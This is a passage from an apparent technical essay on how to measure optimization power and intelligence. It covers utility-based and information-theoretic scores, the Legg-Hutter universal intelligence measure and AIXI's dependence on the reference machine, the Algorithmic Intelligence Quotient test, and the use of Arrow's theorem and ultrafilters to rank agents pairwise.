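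They also objected that a very bad but impossible outcome could push this score as low as you like. The formula doesn't behave that way. Adding the fate at −1,000 raises the safe treatment's score from 0 to 0.58, because all the ordinary utilities are now almost equally far above the worst, and the shares come close to plain probabilities. A different form of the objection still holds, since an impossible outcome changes the score.

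Altair suggested in 2012 dividing the gain by the size of the baseline's expected utility, which makes the result a percentage improvement. That result no longer depends on the unit of utility, but it still depends on the zero point. Adding 100 to each utility in this example leaves the patient's preferences unchanged but reduces the safe treatment's improvement from 29 percent to 0.7 percent.

### Utility as description length

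Utilities can be converted exactly into bits, but this means giving up the second demand. In information theory, an efficient code gives short codewords to outcomes that a probability model treats as likely. An outcome with probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) showed how to turn any utility function over finitely many outcomes into such a model by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Each outcome's codeword length is then a constant minus its utility, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected length of a description of the world.

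For the patient, the three powers are 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25. The model probabilities are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and the codewords take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The safe treatment takes 1.64 bits and the risky one takes 2.64 on average. This one-bit difference equals the difference between their expected utilities.

If we double the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, the difference becomes two bits. The preferences haven't changed, so the number of bits saved depends on the scale we choose. Wentworth notes that each utility function corresponds to a family of models, one for every positive scale factor. Ortega and Braun had already found a similar link in *A conversion between utility and information*. They required rewards to be real numbers, to add up over joint events (the reward of coffee and a croissant is that of the coffee plus that of the croissant given the coffee), and to be higher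 for more probable events. Only functions of the form *k* times the logarithm of the probability meet these requirements, where *k* is any positive number and sets the unit.

A commenter challenged Wentworth with the example of an agent that dislikes a random quarter of all possible states and likes the rest. Steering the world into the liked states narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, however strongly the agent feels. Wentworth answered that this is correct, because the agent's target is very large and a utility change is large or small only relative to other changes in the same utility function. That is a good defence of counting bits once someone has chosen a model of the desired world, but preferences alone don't determine which model to use.

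The equivalence may be more useful as an interpretation than as a measure. The expected description length is the uncertainty that remains in the result plus the mismatch between the actual probabilities and the model's. In our example, the mismatch is 1.64 bits for both treatments, and the extra bit for the risky one is the uncertainty of its coin flip. We can thus describe an agent that maximizes expected utility as making the world predictable and similar to a particular model.

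### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agency, suggested giving up the averaging demand instead. His idea, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel develop, starts with a measure of disturbance, which is how far a plan moves the probabilities from the baseline, regardless of what anyone wants. The plan's optimization is the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least the same expected utility. A plan that greatly changes the probabilities for a small gain is therefore credited only with the small change that would have achieved the same gain.

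For disturbance they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is also the mismatch in Wentworth's formula. The divergence of *q* from *p* is the sum, over all outcomes, of *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*). It is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes that follow *p* with a code designed for *q*. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping them generally changes the result. In Garrabrant's measure, *p* is the baseline and *q* is the altered distribution.

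Suppose there are only two outcomes and an agent raises the chance of the good one from 1/4 to 1/2. The good outcome contributes 1/4 × log₂(1/2), or −0.25, and the bad one contributes 3/4 × log₂(3/2), or 0.44. The total is 0.19 bits.

In the patient's case, the least disturbance to the baseline that matches the safe treatment's expected utility gives the three outcomes, from worst to best, probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the safe treatment scores 0.14 bits. For plans that make things worse, the measure subtracts the least disturbance needed to return to the baseline's expected utility, and the risky treatment scores −0.02 bits. The measure now puts the treatments in the right order and gives their scores the right signs, without using any unit of utility.

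As intended, mixing two plans no longer averages their scores. In the example with two outcomes, tossing a coin to choose between doing nothing and the 0.19-bit plan gives the good outcome a 3/8 chance. This mixture scores 0.05 bits, while the average of the two plans' scores is 0.09. A plan's score is therefore no longer the average of scores for its individual outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without information.

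Another problem is that the score becomes infinite if the agent makes the good outcome certain, because the formula then divides by the bad outcome's new probability, which is zero. A 99 percent chance of success scores 4.2 bits, a 99.9 percent chance scores 6.7, and each further tenfold cut in the chance of failure adds about 2.5 bits, without limit. The AI whose only goal is that a coin not land heads could score at most about 1 bit under Yudkowsky's measure, but here it gets an infinite score for making sure of that outcome.

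MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow infinite scores and list continuity and strict monotonicity among the demands that Garrabrant's measure meets. But continuity fails because an agent that turns a 99.9999 percent chance of success into certainty scores infinity, while the same plan scores zero if success was already certain. Strict monotonicity fails because, when the baseline is certain success, a plan that fails 1 percent of the time and one that fails 99 percent of the time both score minus infinity. Both properties hold if we exclude certainties, which is a substantial restriction for a measure of how reliably agents get what they want.

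Swapping the two distributions inside the divergence makes the score for certain success finite. Raising the probability of success from 1/4 to 1 then scores 2 bits, which matches Yudkowsky's figure, and raising it from 1/4 to 1/2 scores 0.21 bits. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues later proposed a similar measure of how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour. For each level of expected utility, they take the most random policy that reaches it. They then find which of these policies best predicts what the system does, and score how much better that policy predicts than uniformly random choice.

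MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can smell whether cheese lies to its left or right. If it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, it scores 0.28 bits, and if it always does, it scores 1 bit. For a single decision by an agent that does better than chance, the score is the smallest divergence from random choice among policies that do equally well, with the order of the two distributions swapped. Rescaling the utilities has no effect, and the score stays finite. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. They mention that one could add a minus sign in such cases. The maximum score also grows with the number of options, so a perfect agent scores less in a small problem than in a large one.

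### Agents with different goals

This matters little when two agents have the same goal and baseline, because any measure that meets the fifth demand ranks them by expected utility, which we could do without the measure. The comparison is hard when their goals differ, which is the case that led Yudkowsky to reject average utility.

Compare the safe treatment with an agent that wants one particular ticket out of 100 to win a raffle, and raises its chance from 1 percent to 11 percent. If we divide each gain by the range between best and worst, the treatment scores 0.17 and the raffle 0.10. If we divide by the baseline's standard deviation, the treatment scores 0.39 and the raffle 1.01. Both formulas meet the six demands here, and they disagree about which agent optimized more. The demands constrain how a score varies from plan to plan under one goal, and they leave the exchange rate between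 goals open. (Arrow's theorem, which concerns merging several rankings into one, is a separate obstacle.)

Garrabrant's measure has no adjustable unit, but it still doesn't supply the exchange rate, because its comparison across goals depends on which order the person measuring chooses for the two distributions in the divergence. In one order, the treatment gets 0.14 bits and the raffle 0.12. With the distributions swapped, the treatment gets 0.12 and the raffle 0.24, which reverses the ranking. Nothing in either agent's preferences favours one order over the other.

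Some theoretical work doesn't need a unit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents optimizing power as a number *k*. At *k* = 0 the baseline is unchanged, and as *k* grows without limit, the expected value of the agent's target approaches its maximum. These conditions are enough for studying the limit, but they would still hold if we replaced *k* with its square, so they don't determine whether an agent with *k* = 10 is more powerful than an agent of another kind with *k* = 20.

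### Adding up over steps

Most real optimization takes many steps, but formal work on measuring multi-step optimization has barely started. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought this the most interesting direction but didn't settle on a demand. One candidate is Shannon's requirement that amounts add up over independent events. Another is that the score for going from distribution A to distribution C equals the score for going from A to B plus the score for going from B to C.

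Garrabrant's measure fails the second of these badly. Raising the chance of success from 1/4 to 1/2 in one step scores 0.19 bits, but stopping at 3/8 on the way gives a total of 0.10. Splitting the same improvement into 100 equal steps gives about 0.002, and the total approaches zero as the steps get finer. The gain divided by the range adds up over successive steps towards one goal, but not over independent problems. Solving two identical problems together and summing their utilities doubles both the gain and the range, so the pair scores the same as one problem.

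Altair's 2012 proposal included the demand that constant optimization power make expected utility grow exponentially over time. That requires a meaningful zero, which a utility function doesn't have. Using only orderings doesn't help much either. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* points out that an ordering doesn't let us average over a history of states, only pick out one, such as the worst, the median or the best. A commenter on the post replies that no aggregation is needed, because only the later state matters. If an agent cares about having been somewhere, its memory of the visit is part of that state. This works when the process has a natural end. If the process never ends, someone has to choose when to measure, and which of two agents ranks higher can depend on that choice.

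## Averaging over all computable environments

Preferences alone don't show how much success at one goal is worth compared with success at another. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem in their universal intelligence measure by stipulating a common scale, in which the total reward from every environment is between 0 and 1. An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of its responses. Computable environments include games such as chess and, if current physics is right, simulations of our universe.

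### The formula

In symbols, the score of a policy *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum runs over every computable environment *μ* whose total reward can't exceed 1, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the policy's expected total reward in *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Kosoy measures the simplicity of policies the same way. Program length depends on the computer, so the definition has to specify one, called the reference machine. It must be universal, meaning it can imitate any other computer.

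There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter's formula halves the weight with each extra bit of complexity, so an environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of complexity 20 has a weight of about one in a million.

They favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If we had to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test, we would answer 10. But 58 also fits the data, because the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces those four numbers and then 58. An agent that expects simple patterns does better on average only if simple patterns are common among its tests, and the weights ensure that they are.

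*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the aim of tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. However, any weights with a finite total must leave very little for environments beyond some level of complexity, because only finitely many environments fall below any given level. With this use of Occam's razor, the weights become very small at a low level of complexity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which instead compares agents by a kind of vote among environments, objects that environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. If describing chess takes 200 bits more than describing some guessing game, then perfect chess adds less than 10⁻⁶⁰ times as much to the score as perfect guessing.

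The weights also don't reflect how difficult an environment is. A world with intricate physics that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but trivially easy. Legg and Hutter accept this because Occam's razor applies to an agent's hypotheses about the world, not to how hard it is to find a good strategy there.

### From random choice to AIXI

An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity. Deep Blue also scores very low, since it does well only at chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic learner that keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action and usually repeats the best one. Agents that remember more or look further ahead score higher still. In one test environment, a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward every cycle, while climbing earns nothing at first and then a much larger reward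 on the way down. Only an agent that plans at least two cycles ahead will climb on purpose. Legg and Hutter leave open where humans rank, because so much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

The highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. An agent's universal intelligence equals its expected reward when its environment is drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities, and the agent doesn't know which one was drawn. AIXI maximizes this expected reward. It starts with the weights as its beliefs, updates them by Bayes's rule after each observation, and always picks the action with the highest expected total future reward.

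According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI's optimality means only that no other agent has a higher expected reward when simpler environments get more weight. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note, except that the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A sensible player has noticed the pattern by then, says "yes" and dies, while a less intelligent player who happens to say "no" survives. The sensible player still has the better policy under this weighting, because a game in which "yes" always pays is simpler than one with a deadly exception and so gets more weight.

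Once someone has fixed the reference machine, every policy has a number, which gives a total ranking. Legg and Hutter count it as an advantage that we can compare very different agents directly on a single scale. But for most pairs, we can't find out which agent ranks higher, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. AIXI isn't computable either.

The measure captures competence in one respect, since all agents face the same environments with the same available actions. But it doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses, a gap that *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also notes. Legg and Hutter left this out deliberately, arguing that a rat with human-level problem-solving wouldn't be *more* intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They would even give a high score to an impossibly large table of prepared answers, if it worked. The exhaustive searcher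 that troubled Yudkowsky's readers therefore gets full credit under this measure, as long as it answers in time.

### Three agents on two machines

Suppose strategy, persuasion and manual dexterity are the only environments, and their complexities on some reference machine are 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.675. On another machine, the complexities might be 3, 2 and 1 bits.

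| Complexity of strategy, persuasion, dexterity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.675 | 0.5375 | 0.3625 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.4125 | 0.65 | 0.2125 |

The agents haven't changed, but A leads on the first machine and B on the second. Earlier we found that A beats B whenever dexterity has less than 30 percent of the total weight. Dexterity has 14 percent on the first machine and 57 percent on the second. C comes last on both because positive weights can't reverse dominance.

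As with Kosoy's score, switching machines changes each complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. Legg and Hutter expect this length to be small for reasonable machines. However, the ranking changes in the example even though no complexity changes by more than 2 bits. A difference of 20 bits, less than the length of three typed letters, can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

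Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that using a different reference machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

### The dogmatic prior

Eight years later, Hutter helped to show how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, work with universal priors. A universal prior gives every computable environment a positive weight, with a total of at most 1. The weights 2^(−*K*) are an example, and each reference machine has its own. (Their class of environments is slightly broader than the original one, and they discount later rewards.)

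For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives about 99 percent of its weight to one environment. That environment behaves as AIXI would ordinarily expect until the agent departs from the policy, after which it never gives any reward. The prior spreads the remaining weight in the ordinary way. They call it the dogmatic prior because the threat of losing all future reward makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy as if it were dogma.

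Suppose AIXI expects to earn 2 percent of the maximum reward by doing nothing. If it does anything else, it gets no reward in the threatening environment. It might get the maximum in the ordinary environments, but they have only 1 percent of the weight, so disobeying is worth at most 1 percent of the maximum. AIXI therefore obeys. It also never discovers its mistake, because the threatening environment and the ordinary ones produce the same observations as long as it obeys. It disobeys only if the reward it expects from continuing to obey falls below a threshold, which the designer of the prior can set as low as they like.

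A dogmatic AIXI can do worse than chance. If a task rewards each correctly predicted binary digit and the prior enforces a policy that gets only every third digit right, AIXI will get a third of the digits right, while random guessing gets half.

Three general results follow.

1. AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores as close as you like to the minimum on the ordinary measure. The minimum belongs to an agent that tries to earn as little reward as possible, which is as demanding as trying to earn the most.
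2. With the ordinary AIXI and a different prior in the measure, AIXI can score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. It is enough to put nearly all the weight on an environment that pays nothing forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and pays the maximum forever otherwise.
3. For any computable policy, some universal prior puts its score as close as you like to the maximum. "Do nothing" can be almost the most intelligent policy there is.

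AIXI still comes first whenever the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But then its victory is partly a matter of definition. (Dominance gives no protection here, since Leike and Hutter also prove that no policy dominates another over all computable environments.)

Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. A predictor sees the correct answer after each guess, whatever it guessed, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad prior can stop AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour, and that extra exploration reduces the problem. Leike and Hutter point out that exploring enough to guarantee convergence requires actions that the agent itself expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't fix the measure, because if nearly all the weight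 is on an environment where the first action determines the outcome, an agent that explores later gains nothing.

### Natural machines and symmetric priors

Rejecting the dogmatic prior as contrived and using a natural machine instead would require a definition of "natural", and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Markus Müller tried to give each machine a probability based on how easily other machines simulate it, but no probabilities stay stable under this rule.

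Another idea is to admit only machines that have short translation programs to and from a standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that this requirement wouldn't exclude the dogmatic machine. With the threshold at 1 percent, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one. Translation in the other direction mainly requires describing the standard machine and the enforced policy, and "do nothing" has a very short description.

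*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer. Mixing a universal prior with another suitable prior gives a new universal prior, which is how the dogmatic prior arises. So a class of machines that is good for learning can't allow arbitrary weights. Any natural class must meet this condition, but the condition isn't enough to identify one.

Even sensible machines can favour different agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) compares machines modelled on two programming languages. Lisp describes lists compactly, so a Lisp-like machine would give more weight to environments built from lists. A Prolog-like machine would favour environments with logical rules. If one agent is better with lists and another with logic, their order can depend on the machine. Legg and Veness also suggest a complex machine that resembles the real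 world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. That would make the score more relevant to us, but we could no longer claim that it is independent of any particular world.

A symmetric prior is a more limited fix. It allows negative rewards and pairs each environment with an equally weighted one in which every reward has the opposite sign. An agent that ignores rewards loses in one what it gains in the other, so "do nothing" scores zero. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proves that certain symmetries in Kolmogorov complexity make the intelligence score symmetric too. This gives the scale a sensible zero and rules out some absurd results. But it doesn't determine whether strategy is simpler than dexterity, so the ranking of A and B can still reverse.

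### Accepting relativity

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine. Researchers have since mostly accepted this. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the score to support the idea of a continuum of intelligence that runs past human level towards AIXI, but they say they don't use it literally. They define human-level AI and superintelligence by comparison with people and groups of experts, not by a threshold on the score. They also accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training systems on as much data as possible from interesting sources, though someone still has to decide which sources are interesting. Data can correct a bad prior in an agent, provided that it shows what happens when the agent acts differently.

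Other papers make the dependence explicit. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the uncomputable sum with a finite list of tasks and a difficulty weight for each, which is ordinary scalarization. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's description. The result depends on the domain of inputs and outputs, which the paper considers correct because it holds that intelligence is always relative to some domain.

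*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses language models as reference machines. The test asks an AI system to continue sequences, such as the first letters of the chemical elements. A fixed language model reads the start of each sequence with a hint that lets it continue correctly. Each hint's score is the number of bits needed to encode it, using the model's own word probabilities, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes. The item's difficulty is the lowest score among the hints found. A pattern familiar to people therefore has low difficulty, even if a minimal computer would need a long program for it.

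When Qwen3-14B, a small open model, was the reference machine, 51 of 151 candidate items passed all the checks. Twelve language models took the test, and their success fell as difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79). The difficulty scale predicts performance well, including for systems much stronger than the reference machine.

The choice of reference machine still affected the ranking. With Qwen3-14B as the machine, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because its fitted success rate fell to two thirds at 69 bits, compared with 59 for Gemini. With Phi-4, another small model, the order reversed, with Claude Haiku at 59 bits and Gemini at 71. Each machine certified a different set of items, so chance may explain part of this change. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was far too large for any of the three reference machines to reverse. The test also covers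 only sequences, in which the agent's actions don't affect what it sees next.

### A test that runs

Legg and Veness turned the original measure into a working test of interactive agents, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generate environments by writing random programs in BF, a language with eight instructions, to which they added one that produces random symbols. They sample shorter programs more often, in proportion to their weight, so a plain average of an agent's results approximates the weighted sum. This avoids calculating *K*, but it counts every program that produces an environment, not just the shortest.

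Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Veness therefore discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in one cycle. They also replace the bounded total reward with rewards between −100 and 100 over a fixed number of cycles. They use one random bit to determine whether to reverse the sign of all the rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

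They tested six agents:

- one that acts at random
- one that usually repeats the action with the best average reward so far
- three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation
- MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures

With 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents finished in the order Legg and Veness expected, from random choice up to MC-AIXI. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learned slowly, while the others kept their order. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it had more time to search. These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but they show that changing the length of the test can change which of two agents ranks higher, just as changing the reference machine can.

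Changing the number of symbols, or the order in which the program writes observations and rewards, left the results qualitatively the same. Legg and Veness found this somewhat reassuring, along with the fact that BF was the first machine they tried. But all these variants are very similar. Legg and Veness described their result as one data point and called for tests on other machines.

Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments. The simpler agents' scores matched the originals well, but MC-AIXI's did not. Changing the range of possible observations again made no qualitative difference, but changing the range of actions had some effect, contrary to the original report. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and took the small differences between agents as a sign that its environments may be too simple.

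A later paper, *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024), compared Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods, which train neural networks by reward. The best scores were similar after enough training but differed widely after short training. The test can therefore distinguish fast learners from slow ones, though a single score does not show which an agent is.

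### Goals that one reward can't express

All these versions assume that a goal can be represented by a single number that the environment gives as a reward. Legg and Hutter argue that this isn't very limiting, because an environment can reward anything, including winning a game or solving a puzzle.

There are two objections to measuring an agent by the reward it earns. One is that the agent may not want the reward, as with a gifted person who doesn't care about money and so would earn little in the Two Coins Game. The other is that even an agent that wants the reward must find out what earns it. Legg and Hutter note that in animal experiments this makes it hard to separate learning what the task is from solving it. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, but for simplicity they include it in the environment.

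The other objection is that some goals can't be expressed as a total reward. An agent might want never to reveal a secret and regard a betrayal as equally bad whether it comes early or late. In Legg and Hutter's model, rewards are never negative, so the total never falls. If permanent silence earns more in total than betrayal, the agent must have received nearly all of that total by some point. If it betrays the secret after that, it loses almost no reward.

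Negative rewards solve this case, since the environment can impose a penalty at the moment of betrayal. They don't help represent the preferences of someone who thinks that no amount of money justifies any added risk of a death. If a death subtracts a finite amount from the total reward and money adds anything at all, a small enough risk will be worth taking for the money. A single total also can't represent an agent with incomparable goals, like the person choosing between law and the clarinet.

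We could define intelligence without reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions, including one based on maximizing reward, and favours an extended version of the one based on prediction. This version combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from predictions, so to apply it we still have to know what counts as a benefit to the agent.

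*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead keeps AIXI and replaces its rewards with a utility function over whole histories. It proves that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that the very distant future makes little difference. Continuous utility functions can express many goals that are awkward to state as a stream of rewards, but not the goal of the secret-keeper, for whom a betrayal in a million years is as bad as one tomorrow. To build a measure of intelligence from this version of AIXI, someone would have to decide how much weight to give each utility function, as well as each environment.

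## Comparing agents pair by pair

Legg and Hutter add up rewards over all environments, which requires a weight for each environment and a common scale for success. We can avoid both by asking only which of two agents does better in each environment and treating the answers as votes. A narrow win counts the same as a large one, so we don't have to decide how much success at chess is worth compared with success at persuasion.

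With two agents, the one with more votes is ahead. With three, majority voting can break down.

| Environment | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

X does better than Y in environments 1 and 3, Y does better than Z in 1 and 2, and Z does better than X in 2 and 3. A majority of two environments to one therefore puts X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, even though the order within each environment is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785. Agents A, B and C in the earlier table form no such cycle because A and B both dominate C.

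Cycles also appear in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports one in HELM, a large suite of tests for language models. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each majority here is over three metrics on one set of questions instead of three environments, but the arithmetic is the same.

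### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. Suppose we rank at least three agents in each of two or more environments, and the number of environments is finite. We want a rule that combines these rankings into an overall ranking and meets five conditions.

1. *Any input.* The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
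2. *A total ranking.* The result is transitive and covers every pair.
3. *Unanimity.* If X does better than Y in every environment, X ranks above Y overall.
4. *Independence.* The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each environment orders those two, and not on any other agent.
5. *No dictator.* There is no single environment whose preference between two agents always prevails.

No rule meets all five. Majority voting fails the second condition, and copying the ranking from one favourite environment fails the fifth.

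Many benchmarks rank each model by its win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins. This rule fails the fourth condition. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks. Four tasks rank three models in the order P, Q, R, three rank them Q, R, P, and two rank them R, P, Q. P and Q each win 10 of their 18 comparisons, so they tie for first place. If we add a model S that ranks immediately behind Q on every task, Q gains nine wins and P gains only six. Q then leads by 19 to 16, although neither P nor Q has changed.

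If we rank models by win rate, a developer could raise a model's rank by entering slightly worse copies of it. This is a problem even if S gives us some information about margins, by showing that there is room for another model between Q and P on three of the tasks.

Averaging scores avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, but it again requires a common scale.

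### Infinitely many environments

Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters, but there are infinitely many computable environments. Samuel Alexander uses this difference in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. He considers deterministic agents and environments, and relies on Kirman and Sondermann's 1972 result that Arrow's conditions are compatible when there are infinitely many voters.

The method is to decide in advance which sets of environments win, meaning that their votes settle any comparison. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) explains the four rules that the winning sets must obey.

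1. The empty set doesn't win.
2. Adding environments to a winning set gives another winning set.
3. If a set doesn't win, the set of all the other environments does.
4. The environments that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.

A collection of winning sets that satisfies these rules is an ultrafilter. Ordinary majorities among an odd number of voters satisfy the first three rules but not the fourth. In the table, environments 1 and 2 form a majority, and so do 1 and 3, but these majorities share only environment 1, which is not a majority by itself.

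The fourth rule is there to make the comparison transitive. The proof takes three steps.

- If X ranks above Y, then X does better than Y throughout some winning set.
- If Y ranks above Z, then Y does better than Z throughout some winning set.
- In every environment that these sets share, X does better than Z, and by rule 4 the shared environments win, so X ranks above Z.

With a finite number of environments, the same rule creates a dictator. Suppose there are three and none of them wins alone. By rule 3, every pair of environments wins. Since the pair 1 and 2 wins and the pair 1 and 3 wins, environment 1 wins alone by rule 4, which contradicts the assumption. A similar argument works for any finite number.

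With infinitely many environments, we can keep shrinking the winning sets without ever reaching a single environment. Mathematicians have proved that there are ultrafilters in which no single environment is a winning set, and they call these "free". Each free ultrafilter gives a total ranking of agents with no dictator. For any two agents, exactly one of three sets is a winning set: the environments where the first does better, where the second does better, or where they tie. Adding a third agent doesn't affect the result.

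Alexander uses ultrafilters mainly because they let him prove theorems about how the intelligence of different agents is related. One theorem is about teams. An environment is even or odd according to whether its first observation, coded as a number, is even or odd. The team of A and B acts like A in even environments and like B in odd ones. Alexander proves that if A ranks above A′ and B ranks above B′, then the team of A and B ranks above the team of A′ and B′. By rule 3, either the even environments win or the odd ones do. If the even ones win, then so do the even environments where A does better than A′, and in those the first team does better than the second. The other case works the same way with B and B′.

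Averages don't guarantee this. Suppose even and odd environments have equal weight, and the agents have these scores:

| Agent | Even | Odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B each have a higher average than their counterparts. But the team of A and B uses each agent where that agent is weak, so it scores 0.4 everywhere and loses to the other team, which scores 0.5.

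### What the ultrafilter leaves out

The most obvious drawback is that nobody can write down a free ultrafilter. Proofs that they exist give no example, and logicians have shown that, in a precise sense, giving one is impossible. Alexander says his comparisons are no use for concrete calculation.

The comparisons also ignore margins. Earning 10,000 more reward in an environment counts no more than earning 0.00001 more. Alexander replies that for any environment there is an equivalent one with all the rewards multiplied by 10,000, so the size of a margin means little. This is reasonable, since utilities have no natural unit either. But ignoring margins means that an agent can rank first by doing slightly better throughout a winning set, even if it does disastrously everywhere else.

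Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide a comparison, so removing a finite number of them never changes the result. An agent that does worse than another in the first trillion environments but better in all the others ranks higher, even though every test people ever run could fall within that first trillion. The Legg-Hutter measure has the opposite problem, because a few simple environments nearly determine the score.

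Choosing an ultrafilter also involves value judgments. If X does better in all the even environments and Y in all the odd ones, some free ultrafilters rank X higher and others rank Y higher. The same is true whenever each agent does better than the other in infinitely many environments. All free ultrafilters rank X above Y only if X does better in all but finitely many environments. So for most pairs of very different agents, the order depends on the choice of ultrafilter.

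Alexander accepts this dependence. He calls the ultrafilter a "master-parameter" that covers many choices, such as how much to value early rewards and how much risk to accept. He suggests that different ultrafilters may measure different kinds of intelligence. The position is consistent, but it makes these choices harder to discuss because nobody can write the ultrafilter down. With a weighted average, someone who disagrees can look at the weights and argue for others.

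Alexander also proves that a team of this kind always ties with one of its members. Suppose X succeeds only in even environments and Y only in odd ones, so their team succeeds everywhere. If the even environments decide the comparison, the team only ties with X, even though it dominates X by also succeeding in the infinitely many odd environments. A comparison meant to capture success in a wide range of environments should give the team some credit for succeeding in both kinds.

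The method also works for narrower abilities. To compare chess players, Alexander takes an infinite list of chess programs and lets each environment be a game as White or Black against one of them, with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The two players never have to meet, because both face the same list of opponents. He calls ordinary chess ratings "infinitely more practical" than this method.

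### When agents play each other

In a direct contest, each agent is part of the other's environment, so they face different tests. Even with only one game and perfect data, the results can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

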